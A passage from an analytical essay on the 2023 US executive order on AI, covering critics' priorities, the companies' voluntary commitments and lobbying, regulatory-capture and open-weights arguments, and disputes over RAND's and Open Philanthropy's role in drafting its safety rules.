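Axios credited Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act with helping lay the groundwork for the order's civil-rights language. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have had the Federal Trade Commission require companies to assess the effects, including bias, of automated systems they use for important decisions about people. The order asks for similar assessments only from federal agencies.

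In July 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues asked OMB to have agencies and their suppliers use NIST's risk framework, and the order draws on that framework in several places. Senator Richard Blumenthal said the order mirrored the framework for AI legislation that he had written with a Republican colleague. He overstated the similarity, because their framework would have required developers of advanced models to get a licence, and the order does not.

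### The dispute over attention

Some critics, including Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society, argued that talk of a future catastrophe draws officials' time and public concern away from people whom AI is harming now. Paul Barrett of New York University made a version of this argument in Just Security's collection. He liked much of the order, but thought that by addressing almost every imaginable risk it might fail to put present dangers ahead of "more speculative concerns" about human survival. He added that rules for today's AI would be the best preparation for any worse threat later, because they would give governments something to build on.

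Barrett and the civil-rights groups agreed that present harms should come first, but their priorities could lead to quite different executive orders. Barrett listed deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud as urgent dangers, while the groups were more concerned with housing, jobs and policing.

The order addressed both longer-term risks and immediate harms. Section 1 names discrimination and bias in the same sentence as risks to national security, and sections 7 to 10 contain instructions on the harms that civil-liberties groups had described. Fortune's *AI is lighting a fire under the data privacy debate* (2023) said the order should help with both kinds of risk, and its writer had never seen an American administration so active on privacy. Some campaigners also saw no conflict between the two. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023) praised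 the testing requirements and the measures against discrimination together.

This answers the charge that the order ignored present harms, but not the worry about priorities, because an agency with too few experts cannot do everything at once. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Scientific American that less than one per cent of new PhDs in AI go into government, and that he could verify fewer than half of the actions required by earlier orders on AI. If officials could not finish all the work, they would probably complete the companies' reporting requirement, which had an early deadline, before a set of best practices. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted more enforcement against biased algorithms.

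Still, much of the work fell to different people. The Justice Department's civil-rights lawyers would investigate landlords, while the Energy Department's scientists would test whether models could help make biological weapons. Competition between the two kinds of work was more likely at NIST and in the White House, which were involved in both.

The objection is weakest on policing, where the groups were most disappointed. In 2021 they had asked Biden to suspend federal use of face recognition. He had not done so by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and fears of catastrophe became a major subject in Washington, so something other than those fears must have kept him from acting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who helped write the administration's AI principles, told Boak and O'Brien that one of the hardest questions inside the government was what to do about law enforcement's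 use of AI, including at the border.

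## What AI companies and trade groups wanted

In 2023 the companies building the largest AI models offered to adopt testing, security and labelling measures, and some asked for a licensing system, which the order did not create. Trade groups representing many of the same companies preferred voluntary standards, and one called the order a "red tape wishlist". Developers that publish their model weights and investors who back small firms worried that only the largest companies could follow the rules.

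### The July 2023 commitments

At the May White House meeting, officials told the four chief executives to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of Reed. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* credits the administration with crafting the commitments and bringing the industry together to "hammer out" the steps. Neither account shows who suggested which commitment.

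On 21 July the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to the text. The announcement, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, mentioned that officials were already preparing an executive order. The companies' eight promises appear in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

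- have staff and outsiders red-team new models for weapons risks, hacking ability, use of tools, self-copying, and bias
- share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from the company's own staff
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
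- publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these commitments were easy for the companies to make because they already had good commercial reasons to guard their model weights, which the document describes as core intellectual property, and to sell AI for medical research. Testing by outsiders and publishing the results were more demanding, though OpenAI was already doing some of both. It told the government in a submission that June that it gave outside testers early access to its models and had published reports on GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

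The July promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any yet released, so no company had to test a product already on the market. Ee and O'Brien, writing for the research institute GovAI, noted this explicit focus on the most advanced models in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. In September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any generative model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could have released a much better model than its last one without having to test it.

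Labelling suited several companies commercially. Microsoft had announced in May 2023 that it would attach signed data to images from its Bing Image Creator so that other software could check where they came from. Axios noted after the order was signed that Adobe had championed this kind of authentication. The promise did not extend to text, which is much harder to mark. Anthropic told the government that most text watermarks would be fairly easy to defeat.

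The commitments had no penalties, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Some critics called them toothless. Officials replied, according to the Politico profile, that this was what they could achieve in a month. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology-friendly think tank ITIF, thought speed was an advantage of voluntary commitments, because companies and officials can revise them much faster than Congress can pass a law.

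### How much regulation the large developers would accept

The companies had also given their views in a public consultation. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. NTIA counted more than 1,440 comments in response.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Developers might have to disclose large training runs and get a licence to build models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. OpenAI compared this to licensing in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. It suggested computing power as a basis for deciding which developers should have extra duties, and asked the government to define any new rules carefully so that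 everyone could still compete.

Microsoft (2023) went into more detail in a paper dated two days before the White House announcement. It wanted a new regulator to license both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that train them. Developers would give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous abilities and have outsiders test the model at several stages before release. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers in sensitive cases, and might report computing use large enough to suggest a major training run. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the licensing framework proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley a strong step towards effective regulation (Smith, 2023).

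Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed a confidential government registry. Before training a large model, a developer would record its specifications, the computers it would use, the expected completion date and the safety plans. Anthropic also wanted to require red-teaming by outsiders before release. If a model crossed an agreed risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to stop the release and notify regulators. Anthropic acknowledged that nearly everyone skilled in this testing worked at AI companies, so the government would need to develop good outside testing before requiring it.

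The case for these proposals is reasonable. Officials cannot prepare for a model they do not know about, and anyone who has copied a model's weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws the model. A check before release can prevent harm that a lawsuit could only compensate for. The developers also knew more than anyone else about what their next models might do, so their willingness to accept checks was useful evidence that checks were practical.

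Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred that NIST advise the existing regulators of banks, hospitals and other industries. It argued that a financial regulator already understands lending, while a new agency would write general rules that might not suit every industry. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said he was "not opposed" to a new licensing body but wanted a broader approach. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of the industry, who favored existing agencies too. She wanted them to certify AI systems before use, according to what each system was for.

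The order relied heavily on NIST and other existing agencies and did not require licences or create a new regulator, much as Google preferred. Its reporting requirement was considerably lighter than what Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI had said they would accept.

Companies also asked for measures that would help them more directly. Anthropic wanted limits on how much confidential information auditors could see, liability shared with the businesses that use its models, and guidance on when competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Microsoft suggested that an executive order require suppliers of AI for important government decisions to attest that they followed NIST's risk framework. The requirement might have protected people applying for benefits or jobs, but it would also have been easy for Microsoft to meet, since it had helped develop the framework and already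 followed similar rules internally. Microsoft also supported a public registry of high-risk AI systems, so that people could find out where organisations were using them.

### Why the trade groups were less enthusiastic

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, had asked in the same consultation for flexible, voluntary rules based on risk. Most of its members buy AI rather than build the largest models, so licensing could raise their costs without giving them a competitive advantage. The free-market R Street Institute argued that regulators concentrated on worst cases and treated new tools as "guilty until proven innocent". *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes its objection that a costly certification process would delay products that could improve health and living standards.

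After the signing, NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, criticized the order most harshly. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said the government should first have examined how existing regulations could deal with AI. In NetChoice's *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, he warned that the new measures would keep competitors out of the market and let bureaucrats shut down investments "at the whims" of government. He exaggerated the risk of shutdowns, because no clause let an official block a model's release. His point about existing law was stronger, and Buchanan made much the same argument about discrimination.

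Other business groups were more positive. In FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order*, the Chamber said the order showed promise, but that its short, overlapping deadlines left too little time for outside comment and could lead to badly informed rules. It also warned the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stay within the powers Congress had given them. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), whose members include Adobe, Apple and Google, gave the order "top-level support". It was pleased that the review of large models focused on serious risks, but thought some duties on companies did not match those risks. TechNet, another technology group, praised the order for strengthening the workforce and cyber defences.

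ITIF's reaction was mixed. Its president, Rob Atkinson, who had worked with Reed years earlier, told Politico that the country was in a "tech panic cycle" and that the White House should be calming people down. In ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023), Daniel Castro, a vice president, saw a "huge gap between goals and reality" in the order. But Castro also ran the Center for Data Innovation, which welcomed the order the same day. In the center's *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023), analyst Hodan Omaar said the order gave companies long-awaited guidance, but pointed out that reliable methods for red-teaming and for detecting AI content did not yet exist. The two views are compatible, since someone could like the order's direction and still doubt that agencies could carry it out.

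A trade group's statement is weak evidence of what any one member wanted. Axios reported that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged to NetChoice and also to groups that had welcomed the order. Google itself responded cautiously, saying that it was reviewing the order and was confident its existing practices would be consistent with it.

### Visas, research computing and patents

Section 5 of the order contained much that business groups had wanted for years. In a statement on the White House's page of praise for the order, the Chamber approved of attracting highly skilled workers. SIIA supported the immigration measures and wider access to research computing.

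The Federal Register text gave the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to speed up visa processing for people coming to work on or study AI. Homeland Security also had to clarify the immigration routes for researchers of exceptional ability and start-up founders, and continue modernising the H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. State had to consider letting more visa holders renew without leaving the country. Many of these instructions only required an agency to consider a change, and Biden could not raise the annual limit on H-1B visas, which Congress sets. Still, companies could benefit from faster appointments and clearer rules without accepting any duty in return.

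The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared collection of computing power, data and models. University researchers often cannot afford the computers that large companies use. Microsoft had already offered to discuss taking part, so the pilot could help academics and introduce them to contributing companies' products. The order also called for at least four new AI research institutes, on top of the existing 25, and a training programme for 500 researchers by 2025.

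The order gave the patent office 120 days to explain, with examples, who counts as the inventor when AI contributes to an invention. This mattered to AI developers and to companies that use AI in research, such as drug companies. A separate programme would help developers deal with theft of their intellectual property. The order did not settle whether companies could train models on copyrighted books and pictures without permission, which was one of the costliest legal issues they faced. It only asked for recommendations on copyright after the Copyright Office had finished a study.

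### What large companies had reason to dislike

Section 5.3 told agencies working on AI to use their powers to promote competition. They were to address concentrated control of key inputs, such as chips and computing power, and to stop dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors. This could particularly affect Google and Microsoft, which both rented computing power to companies that competed with their own AI products. SIIA objected to the clause on the FTC, calling it a "directive" that would undermine American leadership in technology. The clause only encouraged the FTC to act, but the commission's chair at the time, Lina Khan, was a well-known critic of large technology companies.

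The drafters' own views made the section a more credible threat. Reed had helped Khan and two other antitrust advocates, Tim Wu and Jonathan Kanter, get jobs in the administration, and he kept a mug on his desk with their names on it. Wu recalled that Reed had been serious from the start about restraining the industry's power. Before joining the White House, Reed co-wrote an essay calling for an end to internet companies' legal immunity for what their users post.

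The same section offered small firms some help, including easier access to chip research facilities and up to $2 million in prize money for programmes that support AI start-ups. The prize money was far less than the cost of training a leading model.

Section 6, on workers, gave the Labor Department 180 days to write best practices for employers, covering jobs lost to AI, pay and safety, and the data that employers collect about their staff. The order's principles also supported collective bargaining and opposed "undue worker surveillance". A company that used software to monitor warehouse workers or drivers might have found this unwelcome. The section gave unions official support for their arguments but placed few new obligations on employers. The best practices were voluntary, and agencies only had to consider encouraging them in their own programmes. Labor separately had to remind employers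 that existing law still required them to pay people for all the hours they worked when AI monitored them.

### Open models and the capture argument

On 3 November 2023, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a letter to Biden from a group of investors, founders and researchers. They feared that the order could restrict open-source AI and leave the technology under the control of a few large companies. With an open model, a start-up can build a product without spending heavily on training or depending on a competitor.

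The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model gave developers that publish their models' weights some reason to worry. Stability AI, which publishes many of its models, later said it had language models with about 70 billion parameters, large enough to meet the definition's size requirement. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to have dangerous abilities, and a developer that publishes weights cannot know every way other people will modify them.

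The licensing that Microsoft proposed would have been a more serious problem for open developers. It would have required developers to monitor models after release and control who could use them, depending on the risk. A company can do this when customers reach its model through its own servers, but not once they have downloaded the weights, so an open developer might have been unable to comply however much it spent.

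These worries are part of a broader argument that the safety rules were a form of regulatory capture by the leading companies. It runs as follows:

1. Many compliance costs are about the same for every company, whatever its size. A team costing $1 million a year would take a tenth of a start-up's $10 million budget, but only a thousandth of a $1 billion budget.
2. If a rule applies only to models more powerful than those already on sale, the leading companies can keep earning money from their existing models without new duties, while a challenger with a better model has to comply from the start.
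3. Officials depend on the leading companies for technical knowledge, so those companies help decide what the rule requires and where its threshold lies.
4. The leading companies can therefore support rules in the name of safety that also protect them from competitors.

The order's history supports parts of this. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic attended the May meeting and helped write their own commitments, which exempted the models they had already released. The order's general computing threshold was also just above estimates of the computation used for GPT-4. Ian Swanson, head of the AI security company Protect AI, told FedScoop that the White House needed more people in the room than the "big three or big five". Fortune reported that Biden had questioned civil-society advocates as well as technology executives at several gatherings, though hearing advocates' concerns is different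 from drafting a text with companies.

The threshold of 10^26 operations weakens this argument, because a company that could pay for that much computing could probably also afford to write a report. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and large training runs often achieved roughly 40 per cent of a chip's peak. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours of chip time. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost about $140 million, excluding staff.

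Most open models were also far below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of the general threshold. The companies that critics accused of designing the threshold were also the most likely to reach it first.

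Models trained mainly on biological sequences were an exception because their threshold was a thousand times lower. By the same calculation, a training run that reached it would cost about $140,000. A small biotechnology company or a university could spend that much, and the fixed cost of reporting could matter to it. The general threshold could also have covered smaller companies eventually, as better chips made computation cheaper, unless officials raised it.

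The leading AI companies had no common plan. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licensing, which would have been a much greater barrier than the reporting that the order required, but the White House did not adopt it. Google opposed a new agency. NetChoice, a trade group whose members included some of the largest companies in the industry, warned that the order would keep out new competitors. Its opposition is some evidence against the view that the order was meant to protect those companies.

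Some smaller companies and start-up advocates welcomed the order. Timothy Young, head of the AI writing company Jasper, told BigDATAwire (2023) that it protected the public without creating an "unbalanced competitive playing field". The Center for American Entrepreneurship (2023), which represents start-ups, also applauded it. Neither was training models near the threshold, so their approval is weak evidence of how the rules would have affected a company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

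It is also hard to infer a company's motives from the rules it supports. A developer might sincerely fear its next model and also benefit from rules that slow its competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stricter rules, calling on Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). Its proposed computing threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the order. Such rules could burden competitors, but they would also let officials block Anthropic's own releases.

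The line between open and closed developers became less clear after the order. In March 2024, the Commerce Department consulted the public on open weights, as section 4.6 required. Google pointed out in its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) that it had released both closed models and a family of open ones called Gemma. By then, a rule against open weights would have restricted one of the largest companies as well as its smaller challengers.

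Companies can also use their influence to get public money and few obligations, without any rules against competitors. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), EPIC's Ben Winters made this complaint about an earlier federal commission on AI and national security. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, and its members included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon. The commission recommended far more spending on AI but, according to Winters, made no specific proposals to protect people from its harms. By this standard, the order's research support and light duties are better evidence of industry influence than its computing threshold, although limits on presidential power could also explain the light duties.

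## The charge that a donor-funded network wrote the safety rules

In December 2023, about six weeks after the order was signed, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft its safety section, which contains the reporting rules. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, relied on the report in a September 2024 letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to his summary, RAND's senior information scientist and some colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

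### The donor and the people it supported

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find ways to do the most good with their money and careers. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers started a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Many of its members came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some took jobs at AI companies to try to prevent it.

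*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article published 17 days before the order was signed, described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's first fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and so did Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers. Fellows also worked at the defence, homeland security and state departments.

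Jason Matheny connects many of the organisations involved. He was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, and later became RAND's chief executive. In a 2017 speech to effective altruists, he called government jobs "low-hanging fruit" and said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* quotes a former defence official who accuses him of deliberately placing people who share his fears about AI. RAND replied that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

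### Critics who thought the network crowded out present harms

The first critics mostly wanted more regulation of the AI systems already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's concerns were "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that they would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could comply with it.

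Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint, argued that Congress rarely stays interested in technology for long, so it might act on AI only once. If it used that chance on a hypothetical catastrophe, it might do nothing for people whom algorithms were already turning down for jobs or housing. His argument doesn't require anyone to be corrupt, because a donor who sincerely fears extinction can pay for so many experts on the subject that legislators hear about little else.

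RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about how much Congress could attend to. Venkatasubramanian's argument is weaker when applied to the order, which covered both catastrophic risks and other harms. The network could still have affected how detailed or forceful each section was. To establish that, a critic would need to show that the safety section got binding rules because of the network's advice, and not because the president had a statute he could use.

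### Critics who saw protection for incumbents and censorship

Cruz opened an investigation in July 2024. The White House had announced that agencies had finished everything the order required within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* describes his suspicion that staff paid by outside organizations had done much of the work. He asked the FTC, the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department for the names of those staff.

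In the letter to the FTC, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, Cruz named two officials who had worked for leading AI companies. Paul Christiano, at the government's AI Safety Institute, had led a research team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins, on the National Security Council staff, had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" and using it against their competitors. But he mostly asked who carried out the order, so the answers would provide little evidence about who had written it. The low number of new hires also does not show that outsiders did the work, since Cruz himself listed other ways agencies could have met the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing employees more to do.

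Cruz's September letter added censorship to the charge. He argued that the order would let officials decide what Americans could see and share, and that the people who wrote it had already helped the administration censor social media. He cited a RAND paper about tracking false information in virtual worlds, and two contracts under which RAND studied misinformation for the Department of Homeland Security. These show that RAND researched the subject for the government, but not that it got anyone's posts removed or that the researchers who worked on misinformation also worked on the order.

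The order's text gives this version little support. The interim reporting duty concerned security risks, and the provisions on AI-generated content did not require any company to remove political speech. Cruz also wrote as though every company developing an AI model would have to report, ignoring the computing threshold for reporting.

Both of Cruz's July documents draw on a complaint in Bordelon's October article that fellows might shape policy to suit whoever paid them. Cruz and the critics in that article distrusted the same donor but wanted almost opposite things from an executive order. The critics wanted stronger action against algorithmic discrimination, which Cruz called an "alarmist phrase" meant to justify policing algorithms.

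Republicans later turned the charge mainly against Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused one of the company's founders of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster. In March, MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, reported that Sacks had linked Anthropic's recruits from the Biden administration to a claim by the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had said in 2024 that Biden's officials planned to confine AI to a few large companies under government control and that start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". The order contains no such plan, and its competition section offers start-ups some help, but Andreessen was describing private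 warnings to his team.

By September 2026, the argument had little to do with the order, which Trump had revoked 20 months earlier. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its research chief called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini describe such attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

### The objection to undisclosed drafting

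Some people objected mainly to secrecy and potential conflicts of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the House's outside ethics office, told Bordelon that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, saying that congressional fellows should not draft laws on subjects in which their funders have an interest. Both men spoke about congressional fellows before anyone had reported RAND's part in the order, but their reasoning also applies to an outside institute that supplies draft text to the White House.

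In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group founded by the creator of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. Hiday said this was because the plan was unfinished. That is plausible, since people often circulate drafts privately, but other groups had no chance to dispute a proposal that congressional staff were already reading.

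The main practical defence of outside help is that the government has too few experts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said agencies need permanent specialists to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them, and that he looked forward to programmes like his becoming unnecessary. The shortage of experts is a good reason to ask RAND for advice, but it doesn't justify keeping that advice secret.

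Outside funding also reached the part of the White House most concerned with civil rights, the science office that published the Blueprint in 2022. Earlier that year, Winters criticised an arrangement in which a philanthropic organisation set up by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, indirectly paid the salary of the office's chief of staff. The payments don't show that Schmidt shaped the Blueprint, just as money for RAND doesn't show that Moskovitz shaped the reporting rules. The case for disclosure is the same for both and doesn't depend on whether the resulting policy was good.

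### What the money paid for

The gifts themselves are well documented, mostly by Open Philanthropy's own grant pages and Bordelon's October article.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the centre |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | The first fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
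| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Several projects, including training and China studies |

The usual totals for gifts to RAND in 2023 combine different gifts. The figure of more than $15 million that Bordelon reported in October adds the April and May gifts, while the $16 million in Cruz's letter seems to combine the April and October gifts. The three gifts have different dates and purposes, so they are probably separate, which would make the total for the year $26 million.

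Matheny could decide how RAND spent the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), he put some of the October gift into a fund for research to inform policymakers about technology and security. The April gift had a similar purpose. The money supported the kind of work that could lead to advice on an executive order, but none of the gift descriptions mentions drafting one. The October gift came in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting.

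Hiday said RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and that the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. Such rules can stop a donor from ordering a conclusion, but they are less effective when an institute avoids disappointing a donor because it hopes for another gift.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that donors often support people who already agree with them. This fits the reason Open Philanthropy gave for the April gift, which was that Matheny's past work, including his time at CSET and in the White House, had impressed it. Matheny's 2017 speech also shows that he held these views well before he ran RAND, so the foundation probably did not need to change his mind. It may still have given him more staff and more time to make his case than someone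 with other priorities had. That is enough to support Venkatasubramanian's argument, but not a claim that the donor dictated the rules.

Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. This was wrong, since the money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### How Buchanan came to the White House

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published documents on Buchanan's hiring that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny hired him from CSET, where he ran a project on cybersecurity and AI, to help with the administration's AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits. CSET depended almost entirely on funding from Open Philanthropy, which had given it $97 million.

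The documents weaken one part of the charge. Under this law an outside organisation can pay the salary of someone working in government, and Horizon did so for its fellows. Georgetown also kept paying Buchanan, but the government repaid the university every month, so under this arrangement taxpayers, not the foundation, covered the cost of his White House work.

Buchanan told the paper that he had obeyed the law and the government's ethics requirements, and that he "answered only to President Biden" and senior aides. He added that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. These are fair points about whether the hiring was proper and whom he reported to, but they are weaker evidence about whose advice he sought, because an official can answer only to the president and still rely mostly on former colleagues.

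Buchanan, the president's AI adviser, certainly had the opportunity to affect the order. *Ben Buchanan*, a profile on the website of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, credits him with coordinating the administration's actions on AI. By 2023, RAND's chief executive, Matheny, and its main AI policy researcher, Alstott, had worked together in the Biden White House, and Buchanan had worked for Matheny at Georgetown. The White House could easily have asked RAND for help, but any claim that the request came through Buchanan is a guess. Matheny had left government 16 months before the signing, and Reed, who ran the drafting, had come through Democratic politics, not CSET.

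The main policy example in the Washington Examiner's article is Buchanan's role in restricting chip exports to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged Trump to keep those controls. This is evidence that the company and an official from the network sometimes wanted the same thing, but export controls are a separate policy from the order's safety rules.

### How much RAND drafted

RAND does not deny that it helped. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked. Both statements can be true, because RAND's staff could have done the work without their chief executive.

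The two sides disagree about how much RAND wrote. If an official asked for technical advice and received several pages of proposed wording, RAND might call it expertise and a journalist might call it a draft. The researcher whom Politico described was apparently Alstott, who directed RAND's centre for technology and security policy. Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and name everyone who had worked on the order. The drafts would settle much of the argument, but they don't appear to be public. The order credits the Blueprint and NIST's framework but does not mention RAND.

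Cruz also claimed that the order had adopted all six recommendations that Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, which can be checked by comparing the two texts. Even a close match would not show that RAND had the final say, because White House officials could accept or reject any draft, and agencies and Justice Department lawyers would normally have reviewed the wording too. The evidence supports saying that RAND helped draft the safety section, possibly a good deal of it, but not that it "wrote the rules".

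### Whether Anthropic gained

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. There were also personal connections to the company. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the April and October gifts to RAND, was one of four members of Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Matheny's own connection to Anthropic began in September 2023, when he became a trustee of a body that chooses some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested and requires them to balance the interests of stockholders and the public. Matheny therefore had some responsibility for the company, but no financial stake in it, during the last weeks of work on the order. He resigned in December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, according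 to a statement in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nine months later, Cruz's letter still called him a trustee.

None of this shows that the reporting rules benefited Anthropic. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models put the burden on rich companies and so favour smaller ones. Critics replied that such rules would protect the leading companies. That objection is stronger against licensing than against the order's reporting rules, which are inexpensive to follow.

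Licensing is also the best test of whether the donor's network shared Anthropic's aims, and in 2023 the two seem to have differed. Matheny recommended licensing to Congress, Alstott had drafted a plan for it, and a researcher at another think tank, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, supported it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI wanted licences, and it too had ties to the donor, including a $30 million grant in 2017. But a network that was simply working for the company in which Moskovitz had invested would be unlikely to have promoted a policy that one of the company's founders publicly opposed.

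Moskovitz said he had invested to promote safety and would put any returns into his philanthropy. This would keep him from getting richer, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give his foundation more to spend. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

The connections became closer after the order. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by February 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* describes Buchanan as an adviser to the company and names two other former Biden officials it had hired. The officials may have been sympathetic to Anthropic all along, or the company may only have valued people who knew AI policy. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that the foundation is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and is likely to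 handle much of the money that people at AI companies give away after the companies go public. If so, it will have more reason to want Anthropic to prosper than it had in 2023, though its chief executive said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

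## Where the testing and reporting rules came from

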